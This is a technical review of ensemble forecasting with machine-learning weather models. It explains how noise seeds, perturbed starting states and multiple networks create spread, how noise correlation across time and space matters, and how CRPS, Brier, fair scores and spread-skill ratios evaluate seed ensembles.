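*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares the variance of winds in 50-member ensemble forecasts that began on 26 June 2021. One of the models is NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physics equations and neural networks whose members share one unperturbed starting state and differ only in their noise. At scales of about 4,000 km and above, its variance began below that of ECMWF's conventional ensemble and caught up after about 12 hours. At about 400 km,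 its variance began at less than a tenth of the ECMWF ensemble's and did not catch up.

Noise inside a model can therefore replace perturbed starting states at some scales but not at others. GenCast did better in the same test. Its variance was close to the conventional ensemble's from its first output, 12 hours ahead, even at 400 km. But similar total variance doesn't show that the spread comes from the right sources, and the test covers only one starting date.

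### Perturbed starting states with a fixed seed

The opposite experiment gives every member the same noise and varies only the starting state. Selz and Craig ran GenCast this way in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) to study how tiny disturbances grow. Different seeds would have produced differences far larger than the disturbances. Their five members started from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere, with EDA perturbations reduced to a thousandth of their normal size.

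In a physics-based model with 2.5 km resolution, the variance between members grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. GenCast's initial growth was only slightly faster than the slow growth typical of large weather systems, and its early differences were spread evenly across the map, like numerical noise. The researchers could not run GenCast on a CPU to test whether numerical noise was the cause, but two other models lost their fast early growth when moved from GPUs to CPUs.

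Hassanzadeh and colleagues applied the fixed-seed method to a diffusion model trained on 40 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. They ran 16 members from each of many starting dates, keeping the sampling seed constant and perturbing the starting states by different amounts. In PlaSim, the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the diffusion model, the spread grew at the same exponential rate whatever the size of the perturbation, so small perturbations stayed small for too long. With large perturbations, the two models behaved similarly.

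The behaviour with large disturbances matters more for today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the very fast growth dominates only once starting errors fall to about 10% of their current size. The fixed-seed results therefore don't show that an ordinary GenCast ensemble, with realistic starting errors and different seeds, is too narrow.

A fixed-seed ensemble also doesn't measure initial-condition uncertainty exactly. Suppose the starting state and the seed are each +1 or −1 with even odds, and the forecast is their product. Changing either one alone flips the forecast, so the variance is 1 whether the forecaster varies the seed, the state, or both. The separate variances therefore don't add up to the total. Under the law of total variance, all of this variance is outcome randomness, since the forecast averages zero for either state. To isolate the effect of the state, a forecaster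 has to average over many seeds for each starting state and then compare the averages.

### One driving forecast or fifty

Some diffusion models add fine detail to another model's coarse forecast, a task known as downscaling. These models take the coarse forecast as input instead of a starting state, so if they are given only one coarse forecast, all the spread comes from the seeds.

Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the spread from seeds alone with the spread when the input forecasts also vary. They trained one diffusion model on 1 km maps of summer rainfall over Switzerland and used it to add detail to ECMWF forecasts of two severe storms, in June 2018 and June 2021. They ran the model with 50 seeds on the single unperturbed forecast, and with one seed on each of ECMWF's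 50 perturbed forecasts. The table gives the spread-skill ratios for forecasts made one, two and three weeks ahead.

| Ensemble | 2018 storm: 1, 2, 3 weeks | 2021 storm: 1, 2, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's 50 forecasts, without diffusion | 0.44, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.37, 0.31, 0.39 |
| One forecast, 50 seeds | 0.22, 0.13, 0.22 | 0.03, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 50 forecasts, one seed each | 0.66, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.44, 0.62 |

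Running fifty seeds on one forecast gave a lower ratio of spread to error than ECMWF's ensemble had before any diffusion. The combined version had the highest ratio of the three in every column, because the seeds added variation in fine detail to the differences between the driving forecasts. Its CRPS was also better than the single-forecast version's at every lead time, by 12 to 29 percentage points of skill relative to a forecast based on the usual summer rainfall.

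The seeds contributed so little on their own because of how the downscaling method works. It adds enough noise to the coarse forecast to hide features smaller than about 200 km, then removes the noise with the trained network. A different seed changes these smaller features but leaves the broad pattern of rain largely as it was in the driving forecast, even though that pattern is highly uncertain weeks ahead.

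The absolute ratios need some caution because Lima and colleagues chose the storms for being extreme, and even a calibrated ensemble's error tends to exceed its spread when only extreme outcomes are considered. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, since both were tested on the same storms, although two storms are a small sample. The combined version can't show how much each source contributed because each driving forecast received only one seed. Several seeds per forecast would have made it possible to separate the sources.

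### Varying the network

The usual way to sample model uncertainty is to train a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, describes training several copies from different initial weights, with the data in different random batches, and averaging their probabilistic predictions. If the copies all start from one pretrained network, they differ only because of the randomness of training.

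Suppose four networks forecast mean temperatures of 17, 18, 18 and 19 degrees, and each network's forecasts have a variance of 1 across seeds. The four means have a variance of 0.5, so the combined ensemble has a variance of 1.5. A seed ensemble from any one network would contain only two-thirds of that variance.

Alet and colleagues train four networks and run each ensemble member's forecast with just one of them. A biased network tends to push the forecast in the same direction at each step. Switching networks between steps would let their biases partly cancel, and the ensemble would understate the uncertainty about the model.

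Measuring the disagreement between networks also takes many seeds. In the worked example, model uncertainty contributes 0.1. If a forecaster runs ten seeds per network from the same starting state, random variation between seeds adds about 0.06 (0.6/10) to the variance between the networks' averages. Without a correction, model uncertainty would look 60% larger than it is.

Deep ensembles can also miss errors that all the networks share. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* separates disagreement due to which data were available from disagreement due to randomness in training. Retraining on identical data varies only the training randomness. If ERA5 rainfall is wrong somewhere, every network will learn the same error, so the spread between them won't reflect it.

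### Model uncertainty from one trained diffusion model

Training a large diffusion model several times takes a lot of compute, so some researchers try to estimate model uncertainty from a single network. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that the variance of the samples can't provide this estimate, because it mixes sampling randomness with the effects of model uncertainty. A seed ensemble uses one fixed set of weights, so its spread doesn't directly include variation between models. But gaps in what the network learned can still make its forecast distribution too wide or too narrow. A wide spread may therefore reflect weather that is hard to predict, or a situation that was rare in the training data.

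Their method, FLARE, holds all the sampling randomness fixed and estimates how far the result would move if the weights changed within a plausible range:

1. It approximates the plausible weights by a bell curve around the trained ones. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.
2. At each denoising step, it calculates how sensitive the network's output is to the weights and converts the uncertainty in the weights into uncertainty in the partly denoised sample.
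3. It carries this uncertainty forward to the next step, adds the new contribution and continues until the sample is clean.

A calculation over all the weights would be too large, so FLARE uses a random subset drawn from every layer. An earlier method, BayesDiff, uses only the last layer and also includes the sampling noise in its estimate. HyperDiffusion trains an additional network to produce varied weights, which adds complexity and increases the computation needed for training.

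Gupta and colleagues compared FLARE with BayesDiff on a model trained on nine separate clusters of points. Diffusion models sometimes generate points between clusters, where there were no training data. BayesDiff gave these points low uncertainty, whereas FLARE gave them high uncertainty, so it could filter them out. FLARE also filtered out implausible samples better than the alternatives in tests on artificial time series.

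These tests measured how well FLARE removes bad samples, so they don't establish that it could calibrate a forecast. A forecaster could in principle add FLARE's variance to the variance between seeds, but the experiments didn't check whether the combined spread would match forecast errors. FLARE's bell curve covers weights close to one trained network, so it can miss very different networks that fit the data equally well. As FLARE carries uncertainty from step to step, it also ignores how a change in the sample would affect the network's next estimate.

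## What must be independent for seeds to count as separate draws?

A 50-member ensemble supports a probability estimate only if its members are separate draws, meaning that once the inputs and the network are fixed, one member's forecast gives no information about another's. Forecasters rely on this when they estimate the chance of rain from the share of members that predict it, estimate the error of an ensemble mean, or correct a score for ensemble size.

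Values within a single ensemble member should depend on each other. For example, a storm over one town tonight makes rain more likely in the next town and tomorrow morning. The model's designers choose how the random noise contributes to this dependence across time, space and variables, and noise correlated within a member can be harmless.

### Noise across lead times

GenCast draws new, independent noise for every 12-hour step. Its forecasts are still consistent over time because each step starts from the weather that the previous step produced.

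Andrae and colleagues' model has no such link, because it forecasts any lead time directly from today's weather. It learns the distribution of the weather at noon tomorrow and, separately, at 1 p.m. If a forecaster redraws the noise for each hour, every map is a valid draw for its own hour, but the sequence of maps is not a valid trajectory.

Suppose the chance of rain is 30% in each of the two hours, and the chance of rain in both is 25%. The chance of rain in at least one hour is then 35%. If the noise is redrawn for each hour, the two hours are independent, so the model gives a 9% chance of rain in both and a 51% chance in at least one. The hourly probabilities are correct, but for a picnic spanning both hours, the forecast overstates the chance of rain by 16 percentage points.

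Andrae and colleagues' simplest remedy is to use one noise field for all of a member's lead times. The sampler's equation can also be solved backwards, so we could recover the noise from a member's map at one lead time and then calculate its map at every other lead time. But in real weather, the same conditions at noon can lead to different afternoons. In the rain example, if the noise is a single number, the highest 30% of draws produce rain at both hours and the rest produce rain at neither, so rain never starts or stops between noon and 1 p.m.

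Their second remedy lets the noise drift. It follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random path that is constantly pulled back towards zero:

dZ = −ρZ dt + √(2ρ) dW,

where dW is a small random kick and ρ sets how quickly the process forgets its past. To move from lead time t₁ to t₂, the algorithm draws fresh standard noise ν and calculates

z₂ = e^(−ρ(t₂ − t₁)) z₁ + √(1 − e^(−2ρ(t₂ − t₁))) ν.

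The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so z₂ has the same variance as z₁ and is still valid starting noise. The correlation between z₁ and z₂ is e^(−ρ(t₂ − t₁)). Setting ρ = 0 gives the fixed noise field, and letting ρ go to infinity gives redrawn noise.

Andrae and colleagues used ρ = ln 10 as the intermediate value in their tests. If time is measured in days, the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between times 24 hours apart and about 0.91 between times one hour apart. The table applies each choice to the rain example, again with a single number as the noise.

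| Noise at noon and 1 p.m. | Rain at both hours | Rain at one or both |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn | 9% | 51% |
| Correlation 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Fixed | 30% | 30% |
| True weather in the example | 25% | 35% |

The middle value does well here only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Training cannot determine the right ρ because the loss treats each lead time separately. Any probability that spans several lead times, such as the chance of a three-day dry spell, therefore depends on a ρ that the model did not learn.

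All the versions have the same distribution at any single lead time, so the usual scores don't distinguish them. Andrae and colleagues instead measured the average absolute hour-to-hour change in temperature at a height of about 1.5 km. They used a model trained on lead times up to 24 hours and compared the results with real data. Redrawn noise gave changes much larger than the real ones. Fixed noise gave changes close to the real ones, but they shrank as the lead time grew. With ρ = ln 10, the changes stopped shrinking but remained somewhat too small, which the researchers attribute to slightly blurry forecasts.

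This test would catch a member that jumps from hour to hour, but it checks only neighbouring hours, so a model could pass it and still give the wrong probability of a long dry spell. The paper also proves continuity only for fixed noise.

Jumping directly to distant lead times works less well as today's weather becomes a weaker guide, so Andrae and colleagues also combine direct jumps with step-by-step forecasting. Their model moves forward in 24-hour steps, each starting from the last, and fills in the hours between with correlated noise. Each step draws its own noise, but they suggest correlating the noise between steps too, to smooth the transition.

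HRRRCast, the regional emulator, feeds each output into the next step, but it also uses a practice from video generation, correlating its noise across forecast hours to avoid "jumpiness" (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*). Fresh noise every hour would presumably redraw details such as the exact position of storm cells.

In a model that steps forward in time, noise that is correlated between steps can change the distribution at each lead time. The model is trained with noise that is independent of the input weather, but noise that persists between steps is related to the input because it helped produce that input. Suppose a temperature anomaly starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by 0.8 and adds noise with a variance of 1. After two steps with independent noise, the variance is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. If the noise in the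 two steps has a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 to 2.44, and the standard deviation is 22% larger.

The wider spread could be more realistic if features missing from the model's input, such as small pockets of moisture, persist for several hours. But the model hasn't learned how long they persist, so a forecaster would have to check the spread against observations.

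### Noise across the map

The noise at neighbouring grid points doesn't have to be independent either. GenCast uses a latitude-longitude grid, so east-west neighbours are 28 km apart at the equator but about 5 km apart at 80° latitude. Independent noise at every point would therefore contain more fine detail near the poles than elsewhere.

Price and colleagues instead draw noise evenly over the sphere. They build it from spherical harmonics, the wave patterns that fit on a globe, with equal strength at every scale down to the finest the grid can resolve everywhere. Values at neighbouring points near the poles are clearly correlated. They found that noise drawn independently at each grid point also worked, but the spherical noise gave a small, consistent improvement.

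Correlated noise is valid as long as training and sampling use the same kind. If the noise has covariance s²C instead of s²I, the denoiser D still learns the average outcome given a noisy state x. The ODE that turns noise into forecasts is also still dx/ds = (x − D)/s, because C appears in the score but cancels when the ODE is written in terms of D.

FGN, Alet and colleagues' model, which takes in noise but is not a diffusion model, goes much further. At each step, a single list of 32 random numbers affects the whole globe, and the network uses it to produce about 87 million output values. The training loss scores each location separately, so it doesn't directly reward realistic patterns between locations. The researchers suspect these patterns emerge because so few random numbers have to account for the variation everywhere. They also suspect 32 may be slightly too few, since faint honeycomb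 patterns appear in some humidity maps.

Alet and colleagues checked the spatial patterns by averaging each ensemble member over areas from 120 km to 3,828 km wide before scoring. The spread of an area average depends on how the locations within it vary together, so a model that got only the individual locations right would score poorly.

The same issue arises when a forecaster runs a separate forecast for each site. Suppose 100 wind farms each have a forecast spread (standard deviation) of 1 megawatt, and the true correlation between any two farms is 0.3. The total output has a variance of 100 + 9,900 × 0.3 = 3,070, so its spread is 55 megawatts. If every farm uses different seeds, the ups and downs largely cancel when the members are added, and the spread of the total is only 10 megawatts. If every farm uses the same list of seeds, the first member may be high everywhere and the second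 low everywhere, which in the bell-curve case gives a spread of 100 megawatts. Checking farms one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each farm's forecast distribution is the same either way. A model that forecasts all the farms together can learn the correlation.

### Members that share a starting state or a network

Ensemble members can become dependent even when each has its own noise. GenCast's perturbed starting states come from ten noisy re-estimates of the atmosphere, so a 50-member ensemble must use each about five times, and members with the same starting state share its error.

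In the earlier worked example, outcome randomness had a variance of 0.6 and initial-condition uncertainty 0.3. If 50 members use 50 independent starting states, the sampling variance of the ensemble mean is 0.9/50 = 0.018. If they use ten states with five seeds each, it is 0.3/10 + 0.6/50 = 0.042, about what 21 independent members would give. Running more seeds on the same ten states cannot bring the variance below 0.03, which is what 30 independent members would give.

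Price and colleagues therefore did not use fair CRPS, which estimates the score an infinitely large ensemble would get. That correction assumes the forecaster could keep adding independent members, but adding more would mean reusing the same starting states. For the same reason, they did not apply the equivalent correction to the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events.

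Alet and colleagues made a similar decision for FGN. They generate 14 members from each of four trained networks, 56 in total, and they note that enforcing equal numbers breaks the independence that unbiased scores assume. If the network for each member were chosen at random, the members would be independent draws from the mixture of the four. With equal numbers, two members are slightly less likely to come from the same network than two independent draws would be.

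The effect depends on the number of members. In the earlier example of four networks, each network's forecasts had a variance of 1 and the networks' means had a variance of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. With one member from each network, the usual estimate of variance averages 1.67, which is 11% too high. With 14 members from each, it is less than 1% too high. Giving every network its exact share of the members makes the ensemble mean more accurate.

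These figures treat the four networks as the whole population. If we instead consider all the networks that training could have produced, members from the same network are positively correlated, as are members that share a starting state. So before correcting a score for ensemble size, a forecaster has to decide whether a larger ensemble would have more seeds, more starting states or more networks.

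The spread-skill ratio has a similar requirement, because its correction for ensemble size assumes that the members and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. HRRRCast departs slightly from this assumption. To add variety, it shifts the timing of the global forecast used at the edges of its region by different amounts for different members, starting after 12 hours. Member 0 always receives the unshifted forecast, so the members are no longer draws from one distribution.

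### Deliberately opposite noise

Some dependence between members can be useful. In antithetic sampling, one member starts from a field of standard noise z and another from −z. The two fields are equally likely, so each gives a valid member. If the two forecasts err in opposite directions, their average is more accurate than that of two independent members.

*Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs on image generators. After the average image was subtracted, the two images in a pair had a correlation of −0.77 to −0.86 for three models that generate images without a prompt. The correlation was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and −0.45 for a model that generates images of a given class. Independent pairs had a correlation of about zero.

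We might expect this because the bell-curve formula for the sampler adds a fixed multiple of the noise to the mean, so z and −z land at mirror-image points around the mean. Real denoisers aren't linear, but Jia and colleagues found that they are close to antisymmetric, meaning that negating the input approximately negates the output, apart from a constant shift. Each sampling step therefore keeps the pair on roughly opposite sides.

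If the quantity of interest has correlation r within pairs, the standard error of its estimated mean is √(1 + r) times the error with the same number of independent seeds. At r = −0.8 the factor is 0.45, so 50 paired members estimate the mean as precisely as 250 independent ones. For simple image statistics such as average brightness, Jia and colleagues found that independent sampling would need 3 to 136 times as many images to match the pairs or related designs. The gain was only 1.3 to 1.8 times when they estimated the error of reconstructed faces.

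Forecasters often want probabilities or quantiles, and the benefit of mirrored noise for these can be small. Suppose an event happens when a single noise value z exceeds a threshold, and its probability p is below one half. Then z and −z can't both trigger it, and the correlation between the two results is −p/(1 − p), which is almost zero for rare events. The table gives the result for a normally distributed forecast with a perfectly mirrored pair.

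| Quantity estimated | Correlation within a pair | Standard error relative to independent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of a 30% event | −0.43 | 0.76 |
| Probability of a 10% event | −0.11 | 0.94 |
| Probability of a 1% event | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Variance | +1 | 1.41 |

Quantiles follow the same pattern, because the error in an estimated quantile is approximately the error in the corresponding probability divided by the density there. Pairing z with −z makes the estimated median much more precise but barely helps with the 99th percentile. It makes the estimated variance less precise than independent seeds would, because z and −z are equally far from the mean and the second member adds no information about the width. Independent seeds are therefore better for measuring spread.

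Corrections for ensemble size also fail with mirrored pairs. The usual variance estimate for M perfectly mirrored members is too large by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it is 2% too high for 50 members and 100% too high for a single pair. Jia and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the pair averages, which are independent of each other.

The method also extends to groups of K. It draws K independent noise fields, subtracts their average from each, and multiplies the results by √(K/(K − 1)). Each resulting field is still standard noise, but any two have a correlation of −1/(K − 1). Groups of eight did much better than pairs for the brightness of generated faces, but the two performed similarly in most other tests.

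These experiments used images. In a forecast built step by step, a forecaster would have to negate the noise at every step, and the mirror symmetry would probably weaken as the weather in the two members diverged.

### Reusing seeds

If a forecaster runs five batches of ten members on five machines with the same inputs and uses seeds 0 to 9 on each, the ensemble of 50 contains only ten different forecasts. The standard errors of its probabilities are √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the forecaster would expect from 50 independent members.

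Reusing one list of seeds on different dates keeps each day's members independent of each other, but it can repeat the same sampling error every day. The average of ten random numbers is typically off from zero by about 0.32 standard deviations. In the bell-curve example, the same ten seeds would push the ensemble mean in the same direction every day, and after a year of forecasts this would look like a bias in the model. With new seeds each day, the errors average out.

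Shared seeds are useful for comparisons. Selz and Craig fixed the seed to test tiny disturbances, and giving two versions of a model the same seeds removes much of the random variation from the difference between their forecasts.

### Choosing seeds after the fact

Suppose rain has a 30% chance, and a forecaster runs ten seeds, then presents the one that matched the weather. One calibrated draw is right 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). The best of ten is right 99% of the time, because the ten seeds almost always include both a wet and a dry forecast. The model's skill hasn't changed, and the forecaster could not have known in advance which seed to pick.

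Discarding members before the outcome is known also biases the probabilities if the choice depends on the forecasts. Removing the most extreme 10% of a bell-curve ensemble, half from each end, cuts its spread by 21%. The removed members are the ones that would have shown a chance of unusual weather. Dropping members because their files were corrupted doesn't cause this bias, as long as the corruption is unrelated to the forecasts.

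Choosing seeds by their past accuracy narrows the ensemble too. In the bell-curve example, a seed with noise z always gives the mean plus z standard deviations, so its expected squared error is proportional to 1 + z². Seeds with z near zero therefore have the lowest average error, and this will stay true in future forecasts. An ensemble of these seeds would give good point forecasts but almost no spread.

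Alet and colleagues replaced a training seed after seeing that one of their networks produced unstable forecasts. They found the fault in forecasts for 2022, which they had set aside for development, and reported their final scores on 2023, so the choice could not favour a network that happened to match the weather in the test year.

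## How is an ensemble of seeds scored, and how many seeds are enough?

One day's weather can't show whether a 30% chance of rain was right, because a wet day and a dry day are both consistent with it. Forecasters therefore score an ensemble over many past dates that the model did not see in training. They compute the Brier score and the CRPS by comparing each forecast with its outcome, then average the results. They compute the spread-skill ratio and the rank histogram from all the forecasts together, to test whether the outcomes behave like extra ensemble members.

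### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no event, the usual choice is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% therefore can't improve the expected score by announcing any other number.

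Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property proper. A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute error |p − y| isn't even proper. When the true chance of rain is 30%, an honest forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0% has the lowest possible, 0.30.

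Scores for whole distributions can have the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that statisticians use to choose between models, which adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean. This penalises both vagueness and error, but a point forecast at the outcome's mean gets the best expected score, however uncertain the outcome is.

The squared error of the ensemble mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the correct mean gets the best score. Ensemble-mean RMSE, the square root of this error averaged over dates and places, can therefore reveal errors in the centre of the forecast but doesn't show whether the spread is right. An ensemble drawn from a distribution with the correct mean but half the correct spread would even score slightly better than a calibrated one of the same size, because its mean varies less between sets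 of seeds.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The Brier score needs a definite event, such as more than 10 millimetres of rain. The CRPS removes the choice of threshold by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also has a simpler form:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. Without it, an ensemble would score best if every member sat at the median.

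Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS has the same units as the forecast and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. Deterministic and ensemble forecasts can therefore be scored on the same scale. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed around the best possible mean forecast, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A point forecast at that mean has an average CRPS of 1.60 °C, compared with 1.13 °C for a perfect probability forecast.

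For an ensemble of M members, the standard formula replaces the expectations with averages:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If four members forecast 1, 2, 3 and 6 millimetres of rain and 4 millimetres falls, their absolute errors are 3, 2, 1 and 2 millimetres, which average 2. The six pairs of members differ by 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3 millimetres, which add up to 16. The double sum counts each pair twice, giving 32, and dividing by 2M² = 32 gives 1. The CRPS is therefore 2 − 1 = 1.00 millimetre.

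Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives the same answer. Between 1 and 2 millimetres, a quarter of the members lie below the threshold and the outcome lies above it, so the Brier score is 0.25². It is 0.5² between 2 and 3 and 0.75² between 3 and 4. Between 4 and 6, the outcome and three of the four members lie below the threshold, so the score is 0.25² over a width of 2. The total is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625 + 0.125 = 1.00.

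### Fair scores and ensemble size

The double sum in the standard formula also includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. Dividing by M² therefore understates the average distance between two separate draws. The fair CRPS divides by M(M − 1), the number of real pairs, instead:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M(M − 1)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

In the rainfall example, the second term becomes 32/24 = 1.33, and the fair CRPS is 0.67 millimetres for the same forecast and outcome. The fair score estimates what an infinitely large ensemble from the same model would get, assuming the members are independent.

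In *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) showed that the standard CRPS of an M-member ensemble exceeds that of an infinite one by E|X − X′|/(2M) on average, where X and X′ are two independent members. If the ensemble is perfect, the outcome is on average as far from a member as another member would be, so the ideal score is E|X − X′|/2. A perfect M-member ensemble therefore scores (1 + 1/M) times the ideal on average.

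Two ensembles of different sizes therefore can't be compared on the standard CRPS. In the table's bell-curve example, both ensembles have the right mean, and the true outcomes vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Ensemble | Standard CRPS (°C) | Fair CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spread, 10 members | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| 60% of the correct spread, 50 members | 0.599 | 0.592 |

The standard score ranks the overconfident model first because it has more members. The fair score ranks them correctly.

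Using the same small ensemble size for both models doesn't fully solve the problem. Ferro calculated which spread gives the best standard CRPS in this bell-curve setting in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. It is 0.38 of the correct spread with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 with 50 members, so the distortion is small for an operational weather ensemble but serious in a quick test with a handful of seeds. The Brier score is distorted in the same way. If an event has a 25% chance, a four-member ensemble gets its best expected score by drawing from a distribution that gives the event a 17% chance.

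The extreme case is an ensemble with one member. Suppose the chance of rain is 25%. Ferro shows that a member drawn from the correct probabilities has an expected Brier score of 3/8, which is worse than the 1/4 for a member that always shows a dry day. No useful fair score exists for a single member, because one draw gives no information about spread.

Fair scores work as averages and can look absurd on a single date. Two members at 3 and 5 millimetres have a fair CRPS of zero if 4 millimetres fall, and so do two members at 0 and 100 millimetres. Over many dates, a forecast as wide as the second would less often put both members on the same side of the outcome, but its score would be much worse when it did, and the average would show that the forecast was too wide.

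Ferro, Richardson and Weigel also give a formula for converting a score to any ensemble size, which allows a fair comparison between ensembles of different sizes even when neither is calibrated. In the rainfall example, the average distance between two members is 32/12 = 2.67 millimetres, and a 50-member ensemble from the same model would have an estimated CRPS of 0.69. Many evaluations avoid the need for this conversion by comparing ensembles of the same size. Price and colleagues compared 50 GenCast members with the 50 perturbed members of ECMWF's ensemble, and Alet and colleagues used 56 members each for FGN and GenCast.

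Which version of the score to use depends on its purpose. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the guide to the forecast-scoring library scoringrules, treats the members as the whole forecast by default, because a decision-maker has only those members to use. Researchers who want to judge the distribution behind the members need the fair version. For a seed ensemble with independent noise and one shared starting state, the fair score estimates what more seeds would achieve. Its assumption of independence fails when members reuse starting states or networks (see the previous section).

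A skill score measures a forecast's improvement over a reference, with 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for no improvement. The reference is usually climatology, the long-run frequency of each outcome. Ten members drawn at random from past weather would have an average Brier skill score of −0.10, because the ten members have sampling error that the reference lacks. A slightly negative score can therefore result from a small ensemble alone.

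### The truth as one more member

If a seed ensemble is calibrated, its members and the outcome should be exchangeable, meaning that the outcome should look like another draw from the model. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) splits this requirement into three parts. Over many forecasts, the members and the outcome must have the same mean and variance, and a member must be as strongly correlated with the outcome as with another member.

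The spread-skill ratio follows from this idea. As the first section showed, the mean of M independent draws from the correct distribution has an expected squared error of s²(1 + 1/M), where s² is the variance of the outcome. The RMSE of a perfect ensemble's mean is therefore √((M + 1)/M) times its spread. Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that the relation needs only exchangeability, not independence, and Dirkson and Buehner have given a separate proof. The ratio that should equal 1 is

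√((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE of the ensemble mean.

Some evaluations leave out the correction, which gives a perfect five-member ensemble a ratio of √(5/6), or 0.91, even though it is not under-dispersed. Computing the variance between members with a divisor of M instead of the correct M − 1, as some software does by default, has a larger effect. The table shows what a perfect ensemble would score.

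| Members | No size correction | No size correction, and variance divided by M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These two mistakes alone can't explain HRRRCast's ratio of about 0.6. Its smallest ensemble had three members, and a perfect ensemble of that size would have a ratio of 0.71 even with both mistakes.

The order of averaging also matters. Price and colleagues average the variance over all dates and grid points, then take the square root. Averaging the standard deviations instead makes the spread look smaller. If the spread is 1 degree on one day and 3 degrees on the next, the average standard deviation is 2 degrees, but the square root of the average variance is √5, or about 2.24 degrees. Only the second figure is comparable with the RMSE in the denominator, which is also the square root of an average square.

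The ratio for a single forecast is weak evidence of whether the ensemble is calibrated. In the rainfall example, the mean is 3 millimetres, the spread is 2.16 and the error is 1, so the corrected ratio is 2.4. The ensemble may still be calibrated, because the outcome will sometimes fall close to the mean by chance.

A rank histogram shows how often the outcome takes each rank among the sorted members over many forecasts. In the example, the outcome of 4 millimetres falls between the third and fourth members, so it has rank 4 of 5. With M members there are M + 1 possible ranks. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, every rank is equally likely and the histogram will be flat. A U shape means the outcome falls at or beyond the edges too often, as with an under-dispersed ensemble. A dome means the outcome falls near the middle too often, and a slope usually means the forecasts are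 consistently too high or too low.

Even with a perfect ensemble of M members, the outcome falls outside the range of the members with probability 2/(M + 1), which is 40% for four members and 3.9% for 50. Seeing this on four days in ten with a four-member ensemble is therefore no reason for concern.

The histogram also needs many dates. With 500 independent forecasts and 51 bins, each bin gets about 10 outcomes, give or take about 3 by chance, so even a perfect ensemble can produce an uneven histogram. Neighbouring grid points share the same weather, so adding millions of them doesn't add millions of independent tests. Dirkson and Buehner use a chi-squared test to measure departures from flatness. They also stress that flat histograms and matching spread and error are necessary for calibration but don't prove it.

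A reliability diagram checks the probabilities directly by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and plotting how often the event happened in each group. Small ensembles make this diagram misleading too. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% every day and a perfect model runs ten seeds. On about 10% of days, five seeds will show rain by chance, and the forecast will be 50%. It will rain on only 30% of those days, so the diagram will make the model look overconfident, when the only problem is that it ran too few seeds.

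### What a forecast is worth to a user

The Brier score averages over all possible uses of a probability. Relative economic value instead measures what a forecast is worth to someone with a particular decision to make. The user can pay a cost C to prepare for an event or risk a loss L if it comes without preparation. Preparing pays off on average when the probability exceeds C/L. The score is

REV = (E_clim − E_forecast) / (E_clim − E_perfect),

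where each E is an average expense. E_clim is the cheaper of always preparing and never preparing, and E_perfect is the expense of someone who prepares only when the event is coming. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecast was no better than a fixed policy.

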